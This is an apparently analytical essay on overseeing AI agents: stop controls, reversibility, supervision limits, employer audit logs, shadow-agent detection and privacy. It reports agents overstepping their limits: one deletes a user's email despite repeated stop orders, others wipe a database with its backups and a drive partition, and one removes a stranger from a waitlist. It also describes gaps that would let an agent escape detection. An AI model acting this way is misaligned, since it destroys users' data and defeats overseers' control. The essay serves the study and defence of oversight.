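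Even so, the first row shows a large gap. Failures with no time to intervene make up 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones. Part of this gap comes from the kinds of system involved. Wang and colleagues define agents broadly, and many of their low-autonomy cases are chatbots, whose mistakes usually do no harm until somebody acts on them. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent. But the gap is in the direction the timing condition predicts, since an agent that acts by itself leaves less time between a mistake and its effect.

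### The inbox of a safety researcher

One of the failed stops involved Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She described it on X on February 23, 2026, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces much of her account. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on a Mac mini some distance away.

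Yue had let the agent work on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then asked it to look at her real inbox as well and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that the conversation outgrew the model's working memory. The software then compressed the earlier part of the conversation (known as compaction), which by Yue's account lost her instruction, and the agent began deleting her email.

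Yue saw this on her phone and, according to Tom's Hardware, told the agent to stop twice, in different words, but it continued. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes, which ended the deletions. When she questioned the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had broken her instruction, was sorry, and had saved a rule to get her approval in future.

Krebs on Security (2026) notes that Yue posted screenshots of her orders to stop, and *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called the episode a "rookie mistake". All these accounts rest on her own posts, which are good evidence of what she saw, since she had little reason to invent an embarrassing story, but weaker evidence of the cause. Yue had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

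The accounts also differ on the damage. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted" to delete emails.

Yue quickly noticed the problem and decided what to do, so most of the delay came from stopping the agent. None of the reports establishes why her messages failed. But a message to an agent is more text for the model to process, and it works only if the software delivers it and the model complies, while killing the process requires neither. A reliable stop control therefore has to bypass the model and be reachable from whatever device the user is holding.

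Her original restriction had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against other requests and can still take the prohibited action. If the permissions on Yue's agent had let it read and label her email but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done little harm.

### What people can undo

An action is *reversible* if someone can restore what mattered about the earlier situation soon enough and without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. The same type of action can be reversible in one case and irreversible in another, so actions can't be classified by type alone.

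Restoring a deleted file from a backup is about as close to a true undo as an agent's user can get, but it requires a surviving backup. The agent that deleted the database in nine seconds deleted the backups too. In another incident that Wang and colleagues describe, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Even a successful restoration can come too late, for example if a bid due at noon is recovered at one o'clock.

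No one can undo an email once the recipient has read it. The consultant can write to her client again and explain, which may be enough unless the client has already given her place at the workshop to someone else.

How far a user can remedy the disclosure of a secret depends on what the secret is. If an agent reveals a password, the user can change it so that the old one no longer works. This compensates for the disclosure more than it undoes it, and it does not recover anything a stranger copied before the change. Disclosing a medical diagnosis is worse, because the user cannot replace it.

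A refund can return the full amount of a payment without undoing all its effects. The refund may take days, and meanwhile the user's rent payment may fail and her bank may charge her for it. The shop also has to agree to the refund, so the user can't reverse the payment on her own.

Some actions affect people who have nothing to do with the agent. While exploring a gym's booking system, one user's agent removed another member from a waiting list to find out what it could do. When the user asked it to reverse this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. The user could stop the agent, but the member who lost the place probably didn't know there was anything to complain about.

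Wang and colleagues conclude that an operation can be undone only if its designers preserved what the reversal requires. In practice, this means choosing operations that can be undone, such as having an agent move messages to a trash folder instead of erasing them, or save a draft instead of sending it. If the trash folder keeps messages for 30 days, a user in Yue's position has a month to respond instead of less than a minute, though she must still notice within that month that something is missing.

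### Whether off-switches and rollbacks can work

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) questions whether traditional emergency tools suit agents. A kill-switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to anticipate and specify those events in advance. This will often be impossible for an agent that works on its own in unfamiliar situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier "safe state", but there may be no such state to return to after an irreversible action.

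Gardhouse and colleagues direct this argument at the European Union's AI Act. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires a design that lets overseers interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". This requirement will not apply before December 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act rests on the naive assumptions that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically possible to halt or reverse its actions.

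The point about kill-switches applies mainly to automatic ones, because a person with a stop button does not need a list of triggering events. She does have to notice that something is wrong, which people often fail to do. Automatic triggers can also be general. A rule that pauses an agent after 20 deletions in a minute would have interrupted Yue's agent even if nobody had anticipated compaction. But it would also interrupt clean-ups that users want, and it would miss a single disastrous email.

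The point about rollbacks is harder to answer, because no software can restore a client's opinion or a resold seat. But designers can make irreversible steps rare and have the agent pause before them. To do this, they need to know which operations are irreversible, such as permanent deletion, payment or sending, which is easier than predicting every situation in which an agent might use them. This approach is not foolproof, because an agent can make an irreversible change while only testing what a system allows, as apparently happened with the booking system in the gym case.

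Stopping an agent partway through a task can also be unsafe. Suppose the consultant's agent had found the right booking, but she stopped it after it had cancelled the Thursday flight and before it had bought the Friday one. She would have no flight to Oslo. If the agent instead bought the new seat before cancelling the old one, she could stop it at any point and still have a flight. However, she would briefly be paying for two seats, and might be left with both if the cancellation failed.

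Gardhouse and colleagues add that effective oversight can be costly and can undermine the point of having an autonomous agent. This is clearly true if a person must approve every step, but less so if she approves only the few she could not reverse. Their argument is convincing against adding a stop button to an agent that can already do irreversible damage in seconds, but weaker when the agent's permissions and order of work were chosen with stopping in mind.

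### How many agents one person can supervise

A person who supervises several agents has less time for each. Researchers in robotics call the number of machines one person can handle the *fan-out*, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for it. The *neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The *interaction time* is how long the person needs to get it going again. Then

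fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If the neglect time is 15 minutes and the interaction time is 3 minutes, the fan-out is 15/3 + 1 = 6. The supervisor spends three minutes on the first robot and then three on each of the other five. When she finishes with the sixth, 15 minutes have passed since she left the first, which now needs attention again.

The formula treats interaction time and neglect time as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that interaction time rises with the number of robots, because the supervisor has to remember what each of them was doing. If interaction time rises from three minutes to five, the fan-out falls to four. They also note that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, which raises the fan-out without getting more work done.

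Several robots may also need help at once, so some have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to predictions of how many unmanned aircraft one person could supervise in a simulation. The predicted number fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. Even with a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, it fell by 36%. Reductions of that size would cut the six in the example to about two or four.

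The number of robots a person can manage also depends on her own judgment. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. She manages fewer robots in practice as the gap between the two grows. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person could manage.

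The most serious omission for oversight is the harm an agent can do while unattended. Neglect time ends when a robot stops being useful, and the robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example merely stops at an obstacle and waits. An AI agent can do damage long before its supervisor is due back. If one of the six starts deleting 10 messages a second just as she turns to the next agent, it will delete 9,000 in the 15 minutes before she returns. Six is therefore an estimate of how many agents she can keep busy, and the number she can stop in time may well be one or none.

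*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) accepts that one person cannot review every decision of a large fleet of agents and treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention. Its main remedy is to escalate selected cases to a person. This replaces the fixed round of visits and can greatly shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, provided that something recognises which cases to escalate. An agent in the state Yue described could not recognise them itself, because it had lost the instruction to ask her first.

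### When an agent should wait for a human

An agent that cannot ask about everything needs a way to decide when to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies this choice with a simple model in which a robot can act at once, wait for a person who may switch it off, or switch itself off. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, and the person is reasonably rational, the robot has an incentive to wait, because she will let good actions through and block bad ones.

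The model assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files for its user. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy type, made for version 1.0, or the modern type, made for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

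| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0.

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. The user does not know which code it has, so on version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = +2 and approves. The average payoff over the four cases is

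(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. If the user knows that it works this way, a request for permission tells her that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average is now

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

Garber and colleagues show that the assistant and its user can't do better than this. An assistant that has exactly the same goals as its user can therefore still have a reason to act without her permission, simply because each has information the other lacks.

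That reason disappears if the assistant can tell her which code it has. She then approves only the two good combinations, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always waiting is one of the best policies. This is a reason for permission prompts to include the facts that only the agent has, for example by asking "Run legacy code?" instead of "Run code?"

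Smaller improvements in an overseer's information can have the opposite effect, leaving her with fewer decisions even as the results get better. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first knows only the first digit of her version, and the best policy is for the assistant always to wait. When she knows the full version number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant has to run one type of code without asking to reach it.

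The game simplifies by assuming that the user is perfectly rational, that answering takes her no effort, and that there is only one round. Real users approve most of what they see. If a user approved everything, an assistant that always waited would give her an average payoff of (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1/2, the same as one that ran all the code without asking.

Garber and colleagues also caution that the payoffs may not capture all of a person's preferences, which might include keeping the final say. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes adding a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options. In the file example, a penalty of more than 1.5 whenever the assistant acts without permission or switches itself off would make always waiting its best policy. The user would keep control of every case, but the results would be worse by an average of 3/4.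 That may be acceptable if a mistake could be much worse than a crashed computer.

Finally, the assistant in the game can tell that it has not seen the version number and can work out when that matters. The consultant's agent picked the Madrid booking and gave no sign of doubt, so a policy of asking when unsure would not have helped her. A fixed rule to ask before any cancellation would at least have made the agent ask her, whether or not it had a reason to.

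## Actions on devices and accounts the organisation cannot monitor

A rule that an agent must ask before cancelling anything helps the user who receives the question, but not her employer, which may not know that the agent is running. In the rebooking, the consultant's firm could see only the email to the client. Whether a firm can see more than that depends on why the other steps are missing from its records.

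### Three reasons an action goes unseen

An organisation may be unable to see an agent's action because no record of it exists, because someone else holds the record, or because the record does not show that an agent acted. Each problem needs a different response.

If an agent's actions aren't recorded at the time, nobody can create the record afterwards. A record can be missing because a person runs an agent on her own computer and keeps no log, or because of the settings an administrator chose. In a course for administrators, Anthropic tells companies to switch on recording before their staff get access, because any delay leaves gaps that "can't be filled in later". Records can also be deleted before they are needed. A firm that keeps transcripts for 30 days can't use them to investigate a complaint that arrives 40 days after the event.

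If another party, such as the airline or the provider, holds the record, the organisation can ask for it. But an airline is unlikely to show a customer's private bookings to her employer, and even a helpful one would probably take days to reply. That would be too late for the organisation to prevent the damage, though the record could still help repair it.

A record that does not show the agent's involvement is a less obvious problem, because the record seems complete. The firm's copy of the message to the client, for example, looks like any other email from the consultant, so someone reviewing the mail would have no reason to question it.

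### How an agent comes to look like its user

An agent often enters an account with *borrowed credentials*, meaning the user's own password or login. When the consultant signs in to the airline's website, the site gives her browser a token, a string of characters that stands for her login. An agent working in the same browser sends that token with each request. The airline's server uses the token to find her account, cancels the booking, and logs the same account, time, network address and action as it would if she had clicked the button herself.

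An agent running in the cloud might have an unusual network address, but a local agent's traffic comes from the user's own machine. Anthropic warns administrators about this for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. When Cowork uses a browser, website operators see the traffic as coming from the user's device, even if she is directing the agent from her phone.

A firm that relies on such a log may blame an employee for something she neither did nor knew about, or believe her when she blames the agent for something she did herself.

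Comparing the agent's trace with a second record can establish whether the agent took an action. If the trace shows a tool call to send an email at 10:04:11, and the mail server shows the message leaving at 10:04:12, the agent almost certainly sent it. This check works only if both records exist, their clocks agree, and somebody has access to both.

Providers can record the difference between a user and an agent more directly. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a Cowork session in the cloud has one owner, either a user or an agent. When a scheduled task runs, the record names the agent as the owner and separately lists the person who started it. The airline or mail server receives none of this information unless the agent presents its own identity.

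### Who can see what

The table compares four common arrangements. A *managed* laptop is one the employer configures and can inspect remotely. An *open-weight* model is one anyone can download and run without sending anything to the company that made it.

| Arrangement | User | Employer | Provider | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agent on a work account | The trace shown in the product | The trace, if the employer's plan includes it and recording is on, and effects on the employer's own systems | Prompts, tool calls and results | The action, under the work account |
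| Local agent on a managed laptop | The trace, and changes on the laptop | As above, plus installed software and running programs | Whatever the agent sends to the model | The action, apparently by the user on her laptop |
| Agent on a personal account | The trace shown in the product | Only effects on the employer's own systems | Prompts, tool calls and results | The action, under her private account |
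| Open-weight agent on a private machine | Whatever she has set the agent to log | Only effects on the employer's own systems | Nothing | The action, apparently by the user on her machine |

An employer has less evidence of an agent's actions on a personal account than on a managed laptop. The service where the agent acts has about the same evidence in either case. It nearly always has a record of the action, but the record rarely shows that an agent took it.

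An employer may see less than it expects of what an agent does, even on a laptop it manages. Local Cowork sessions run the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the rest of the laptop. This limits the damage bad code can do, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* acknowledges that it also prevents the employer's security software from inspecting what happens inside. That software can't observe cloud sessions either, because they don't run on the laptop.

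The rebooking does not fit in one row, because the consultant ran her firm's agent on her own laptop and gave it both work and private accounts. What the firm can learn about the flight depends on how she signed in to the agent. If she used her work login and the firm's plan includes transcripts, it could retrieve the tool call that cancelled the Madrid flight, even though the laptop and the airline account are hers. If she used a private subscription, the firm would have only the email.

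### How Cowork's records changed during 2026

Employers have only recently been able to get such transcripts for an agent on a user's machine, and Cowork shows how much their access depends on the provider. According to *Claude Cowork Is a Productivity Test Enterprises May Fail* (Barry, 2026), Cowork launched for individual subscribers on January 12, 2026, and for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans on January 23. At that point it ran only through the desktop app.

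In March, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, an interface that a company's reviewers can use to retrieve activity and conversations. Cowork stored its conversation history on users' computers, where administrators could not manage or export it. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. But Cowork was on by default, and an owner who did not want this had to switch it off for the whole organisation or contact Anthropic.

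A record usually existed, but the employee held it. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* gives, as its most critical reason for keeping the product switched off, that the university would have had no central view of which files Cowork opened or what it did with them.

Event streaming through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending monitoring data to a company's own systems, was a partial remedy. It was already available in March, and Anthropic expanded it when Cowork left preview on April 9, a date given in Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes*. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, each tool call now produces an event that records the tool's name, how long the call took and whether it succeeded. The stream also shows whether the user approved the action, rejected it, or had already given permission. A shared identifier links all the events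 that follow from one prompt.

No events are sent until an administrator supplies an address to receive them. By default, events in current versions leave out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls. For the rebooking, the firm would have learned that several tool calls succeeded, but not that one of them cancelled a flight. The firm could include the missing content for sessions started in the desktop app, but only through its device management software, which is not on the consultant's laptop. The stream never includes this content for sessions started on the web or a phone.

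Full transcripts for local sessions followed on August 11, according to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026). Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced them as a beta for Enterprise customers, with prompts, responses and tool activity in one record. The smaller Team plan still has event streaming but not the Compliance API.

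Anthropic compiles the transcripts on its own servers from the requests that the app sends to the model, so they require no extra software on the user's laptop. They therefore show what the user and the model exchanged, but "not what occurred on the device", as Anthropic puts it. If Cowork wrote a script to clean up a folder, ran it, and got back only the word "done", the transcript would contain the script and that word, but no list of the files that the script deleted. The transcripts also omit the model's reasoning, which in the tests by Zhou and colleagues often contained a warning missing from the final message.

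The August beta excluded several kinds of session, and by November the transcripts still did not cover them:

- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud;
- Claude Code sessions that use a developer's access key instead of an Enterprise login;
- Claude Code sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

According to the November documentation, local sessions are also excluded if they fall under an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data. In organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, coverage of local sessions is limited to those from Cowork and Claude Code, which are kept for at most 30 days instead of the usual six years. Coverage has otherwise grown to include Anthropic's Chrome extension, its add-ins for Microsoft and Google office software, and sessions that users start from Slack.

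Some monitoring gaps arise because the customer wants privacy. A customer can run the Claude desktop app, including Cowork, through another cloud provider. Anthropic says the app then sends conversations only to the endpoint the customer has chosen and stores them only on the user's machine. If that provider is Google or Amazon, Anthropic does not have the conversations and cannot provide transcripts. Anthropic's *Key differences from Claude Enterprise* says Anthropic lacks the technical ability to bring some Enterprise features to this version. The customer can still stream events to its own systems, but unless it locks the device to this arrangement, an employee can bypass it by signing in to Anthropic's ordinary service.

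On November 5, Anthropic's *Release notes* listed further controls for Enterprise plans, including "inference hooks". These send each prompt to a server run by the customer or its vendor, and the server allows or refuses the prompt before Claude answers. The customer can use them to block forbidden requests, but any reasonable filter would allow an ordinary request such as "please rebook my trip".

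Enterprise customers can now get copies of the transcripts of most local Cowork sessions, which in March only the employee had. They can do so only if an administrator has enabled the Compliance API and the employee uses her work login. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because, as Anthropic tells administrators, a record that no one reviews isn't a control.

### Agents that nobody approved

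Transcripts don't help an employer oversee an agent it doesn't know about. Companies that sell security software often publish surveys suggesting that such agents are widespread. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of 492 office workers said they had used an AI tool for work without approval, while 90% of 292 executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their staff used.

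This survey is weak evidence about agents because the question covered any AI tool, including chatbots and writing assistants. Okta sells tools for finding and controlling agents, so it benefits from an alarming result. Every worker surveyed had used AI in the previous three months, which excludes the people least likely to have used an unapproved tool. The share of workers who had used an unapproved tool ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States, so the overall figure depends on the mix of countries. The two percentages do not contradict each other, because the survey did not match executives with workers at the same firms, and a firm can have a clear view of tools it has not approved.

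The survey supports the modest conclusion that a firm should not assume its list of approved tools covers every tool in use. It is harder to know whether the firm can find the others.

### Every agent has a twin

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built a program to find unapproved agents on company Windows laptops and tested it in November 2026. Agents are hard to identify by their typical behaviour, because a lot of ordinary software also keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages. A tool that installs software packages, for example, downloads files and runs commands to set them up.

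Canale and Soulis make the problem precise by describing a running program p as a pair

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)).

Here β is the program's behaviour, such as the other programs it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι is identity, such as the name of the software or of the service it contacts. Two programs a and b are *behavioural twins* if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour must then give

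f(a) = f(b).

If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

They argue that for every agent there is an ordinary program that behaves the same way. For example, suppose an agent contacts a model every five seconds and passes commands to the operating system. Replacing the model's address with that of a public list of software packages turns the agent into an ordinary automation script with the same behaviour. Closer monitoring does not help tell the two apart, just as watching a screen that shows only the total of two bank accounts does not reveal the balance of each.

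The argument is sound, but it shows only that a twin could exist, not that real office software contains many exact ones. Canale and Soulis tested only simple behavioural rules, and they accept that a more sophisticated detector might use finer details, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives, to separate real agents from real automation. Still, near-twins are easy to find. On the first author's laptop, one of the simple rules flagged both the code editor and the Windows desktop program.

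### The test bench

Canale and Soulis therefore used both behaviour and identity to detect agents. Their program, Agent Detector, looks for a process that is connected to a known AI service and has started a command shell, a program that runs typed commands. It also checks settings, installed software and traces of past use against a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 service addresses. It never reads prompts or files. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows a notice that the user must acknowledge, but it does not block the agent.

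The researchers tested it on one laptop with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs, including three exact twins. Most of the agents contacted a real AI service with an invalid key, so the service refused the request and no model ran. Most also sent harmless commands to a shell. The researchers ran every case five times and counted a program as flagged if a detector caught it in most runs.

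| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of programs that run scripts | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The list of names found nothing because none of the artificial agents was a known product. The behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installer. Agent Detector made no mistakes by this count, but Canale and Soulis warn that the results overstate its performance. They had corrected the program after it failed on some of the same cases. It caught two of the agents in only three runs out of five. It also scanned each agent within seconds of the agent starting, whereas in normal use it scans shortly after a user logs on and then once an hour.

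In a test of how timing affects detection, Agent Detector scanned at 40 random moments while one intermittent agent ran for about seven minutes. The agent contacted the model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Agent Detector found it in 15 of the 40 scans (38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 54%).

That is the rate while the agent is working. Suppose a similar agent works for 20 minutes of an hour in which one scan takes place at a random time. The chance of detecting it is

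20/60 × 15/40 = 1/8.

An agent that works every day would probably be found within a couple of weeks, but one used for a single rebooking would probably go undetected.

Long-lasting connections can also be hard to detect. Some AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector tells them apart using a temporary list of the domain names Windows has recently looked up. The researchers kept 12 connections to such services open for six minutes each, and after 295 seconds Agent Detector could no longer link any of them to an AI service. An agent that opens one connection in the morning and keeps it all day would therefore be recognisable only for the first few minutes.

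Agent Detector missed three other agents completely. One reached its model through an intermediary that was not in the catalogue, one finished its five-second run before the scan, and one ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop. Continuous monitoring would probably catch the short-lived agent, although the researchers did not test this. Such monitoring would also collect much more data about the employee.

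### What finding an agent does not reveal

A finding from Agent Detector identifies a tool, a user and a machine, and shows whether the tool is running, recently used or only installed. It does not show what the agent did, which files it changed, or whether the user asked it to. If the firm had detected the consultant's agent running at ten o'clock, it would still not have known that she had lost her flight to Madrid.

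Even an AI product marked as "running" may not be in use. On the test laptop, two background services counted as active although they run whether or not anyone uses the products they belong to. The user's acknowledgement is also uncertain evidence. Canale and Soulis point out that any program with the user's rights can write the same entry in the Windows log. An agent could therefore, in principle, acknowledge the notice about itself.

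Finding an agent also does not find what it has left behind. An agent can write a script, schedule it to run every night and then finish. The script may never contact a model, and it will look like any other automation. Canale and Soulis model how such leftovers could accumulate:

X(t + 1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρ A(t).

X is the number of unapproved tools and scripts in a given month, and δ is the share of them that the firm removes or people abandon each month. A fraction φ are agents, each of which creates σ new items a month. The last term adds what A employees create with their agents, at ρ items per employee a month. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially. With σφ at 10% and removal at 5% a month, the existing stock grows by 5% a month. If the firm raises removal to 15% and each employee adds one item every two months, the total levels off at ten items per employee.

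These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often agents' leftovers create further ones, and Canale and Soulis do not say that any firm is near the threshold. Whatever the true rate, a firm can't deliberately remove a script until it has found it.

### Deployments that bypass the deployer

When an employer can't see an agent's activity, someone else might be able to. Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposals relied mainly on deployers, a term they used to include companies that serve a model to people who build their own agents. They expected a substantial share of agents' activity to go through deployers, because the most capable models were available only through deployers and running one's own system was less convenient.

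They also considered agents that bypass deployers. A user can run a downloadable model on her own hardware or on rented machines. She can also combine systems from several companies, so that no single company handles enough of the agent to justify monitoring it. They suggested two other sources of information for such cases. Companies that rent out computing power could notice very large deployments and ask what they are for. Services such as banks could refuse agents that do not identify themselves.

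Both suggestions have become less useful for ordinary personal agents. The one about computing power was meant for operations with vast numbers of agents, and someone who runs a small model on her laptop doesn't rent computing power. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now make it fairly easy to run a model this way, and the model then produces no outside traffic.

Services would be better off if agents used the interfaces that companies provide for software. Chan and colleagues hoped that most agents would do so because it was convenient, but saw that an agent could avoid these interfaces by imitating a person on the ordinary website. Mainstream products now do this routinely. Cowork has a built-in browser that is on by default in most organisations, and its traffic looks like the user's own, so a bank that wanted to refuse all unidentified agents would first need a way to distinguish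 them from its customers.

There is still a deployer, though. An agent on a private laptop may bypass the employer completely but still send every step to a hosted model. The company that serves the model can then see the prompts and results, as in the third row of the table above. But users can now choose from many such companies. Canale and Soulis describe resellers that offer hundreds of models through one connection, and intermediaries that pass requests on under an unrelated name. Switching between them often means changing only one setting. The employer may therefore not know the name of the company that holds the record.

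Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, reach a similar conclusion about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They compare agents in a company's cloud, agents built into online software, hybrids, and agents that run entirely on local machines. Outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines. The researchers consider traffic to the few companies that serve advanced models the most reliable source of evidence. This judgement rests on 14 expert interviews, and nobody has tested it on a real loss of control. Monitoring that traffic also stops working when the model runs locally, and by then the other sources are unavailable too.

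For an open-weight agent on a private machine, the service may thus hold the only record outside the user's home, and that record is in her name. Chan and colleagues saw a danger in making services close this gap. If useful services admitted only agents from certified companies, users would have to accept those companies' terms, including intrusive logging.

### Whether an employer should see into personal devices

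The discussion so far has treated a missing record as a problem. One can object that an employer should not see what happens on an employee's own laptop, and that its records should therefore leave this out.

The privacy objection to monitoring is stronger for agents than for older software. A personal agent may read its user's messages, check her bank balance and book her medical appointments. Chan and colleagues note that information about an agent can amount to information about its user. They add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because all of an agent's activity passes through one company. An agent's trace would let an employer follow an employee through her errands, which it could not normally do.

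European law already restricts monitoring on machines that the employer owns. Canale and Soulis admit that their detector's hourly findings add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent. In their reading of EU data protection law, an employer can't simply rely on consent, since employees are rarely free to refuse. French law requires employers to tell employees about monitoring beforehand and, in firms with at least 50 staff, to consult the works council. The French data protection authority considers permanent surveillance generally excessive. Canale and Soulis's study does not cover unmanaged personal devices.

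The consultant gave her agent access to a work mailbox, and a client received a false message from that mailbox. Her firm can argue that the agent brought the firm's business onto the private device, and it has good reason to want to know about the message. It can learn about the message from its own mail server, and limit what an agent may do with the mailbox, without looking at her laptop.

Access to the device also matters less now, because a firm can collect an agent's transcripts without it. If the consultant used her work login, a transcript service like Anthropic's would capture the conversation on the provider's servers. The transcript could include her private airline bookings and anything else the agent had read and sent to the model. Anthropic warns that passwords and personal data in these transcripts are not masked. The firm could hold a copy of her private affairs for six years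 without touching her laptop, so a limit that protects only the device leaves much of the objection unaddressed. The employer should also exclude private accounts from monitoring, or at least require a specific reason before anyone opens the transcript of a session that used them.

Some firms may prefer to ban personal devices and accounts for work. A ban sets a clear boundary and may be the only acceptable option for confidential data. But it can also lead employees who find the approved tool slow or awkward to use their own without the firm's knowledge. In Okta's survey, 80% of workers gave the ease of using their own accounts as a reason for using unapproved tools.

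The objection seems to hold for private devices and accounts, but not for the employer's own mailboxes and files. The rebooking falls between the two. The airline account and the card were private, but the trip was for work, and the firm had a legitimate interest in whether its consultant would be in Madrid on Tuesday. The least intrusive way to find out was to ask her, but until the client replied, she would have said in good faith that she was going.

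## Oversight without direct observation

If asking the user tells a firm too little, and inspecting her laptop tells it too much, the firm may conclude that it cannot oversee her agent at all. The reasoning is short:

1. To oversee an agent, an organisation must recognise harmful actions and prevent or repair the harm.
2. To recognise a harmful action, it needs evidence of that action.
3. It has no evidence of what an agent does on private devices and accounts.
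4. It therefore cannot oversee what the agent does there.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Gardhouse and colleagues set an even stricter standard for meaningful oversight, requiring that people can monitor an agent in real time. A complete record that arrives a day late does not meet that standard. But someone who reads the record and repairs the damage has still done much of what oversight is for, so the stricter standard seems right only for harm that nobody can repair later.

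### Testing the argument

The premise that the organisation must recognise the harm itself is the easiest to dispute, because the user can do so instead. She knows what she asked for and can open her own accounts. The organisation then has to find out whether its staff can supervise an agent, and it can test this in a simulated run without seeing anyone's private affairs. Relying on the user works less well when her interests differ from the organisation's. For example, an employee whose agent fills in her expense claims has little reason to look for errors in her favour. It also fails when the user is busy, as the consultant was.

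Nobody can recognise a particular harmful action without some sign of it, but that sign can come later and from somebody else. In the rebooking, it came from the client. If the client replied on Monday, the consultant could still buy another ticket and attend Tuesday's workshop, but a reply on Wednesday would be too late for that and would only explain why she had missed it.

The organisation usually has some evidence. The firm had a copy of the email on its own server, and it may have been able to get a transcript from the provider. It would have had nothing only if the agent ran entirely on private equipment and never connected to the firm's systems. Most of such an agent's activity does not concern the firm, unless someone has given the agent the firm's confidential files.

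An organisation can also limit harm it never detects. If a bank refuses a payment that exceeds a cap, the cap prevents the loss even if nobody recognises the payment as a mistake. This is control without oversight, so it doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the conclusion less alarming.

Firms have long relied on staff they cannot watch. Chan and colleagues mention some ways to supervise people from a distance, such as performance reviews for employees and audits for company managers. But an employee has a career to protect and usually works slowly enough to notice some of her own mistakes. An agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before the next review. Occasional checks on an agent are therefore reasonable only if something else limits the damage it can do between them.

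### Limits set in advance

A limit set in advance restricts what an agent can do before it starts work, and something other than the agent enforces it. An instruction in a prompt does not count, because the agent can misread or lose it. Common limits include:

- *Narrow, expiring credentials*, which permit certain operations on certain resources until a certain time, such as reading a diary until Friday evening.
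- *Spending caps*, which a bank or card company enforces.
- *Forbidden actions*, which the software refuses whatever reason the agent gives, such as permanent deletion.
- *Isolated workspaces*, meaning a folder, mailbox or virtual computer that contains only what the task requires.

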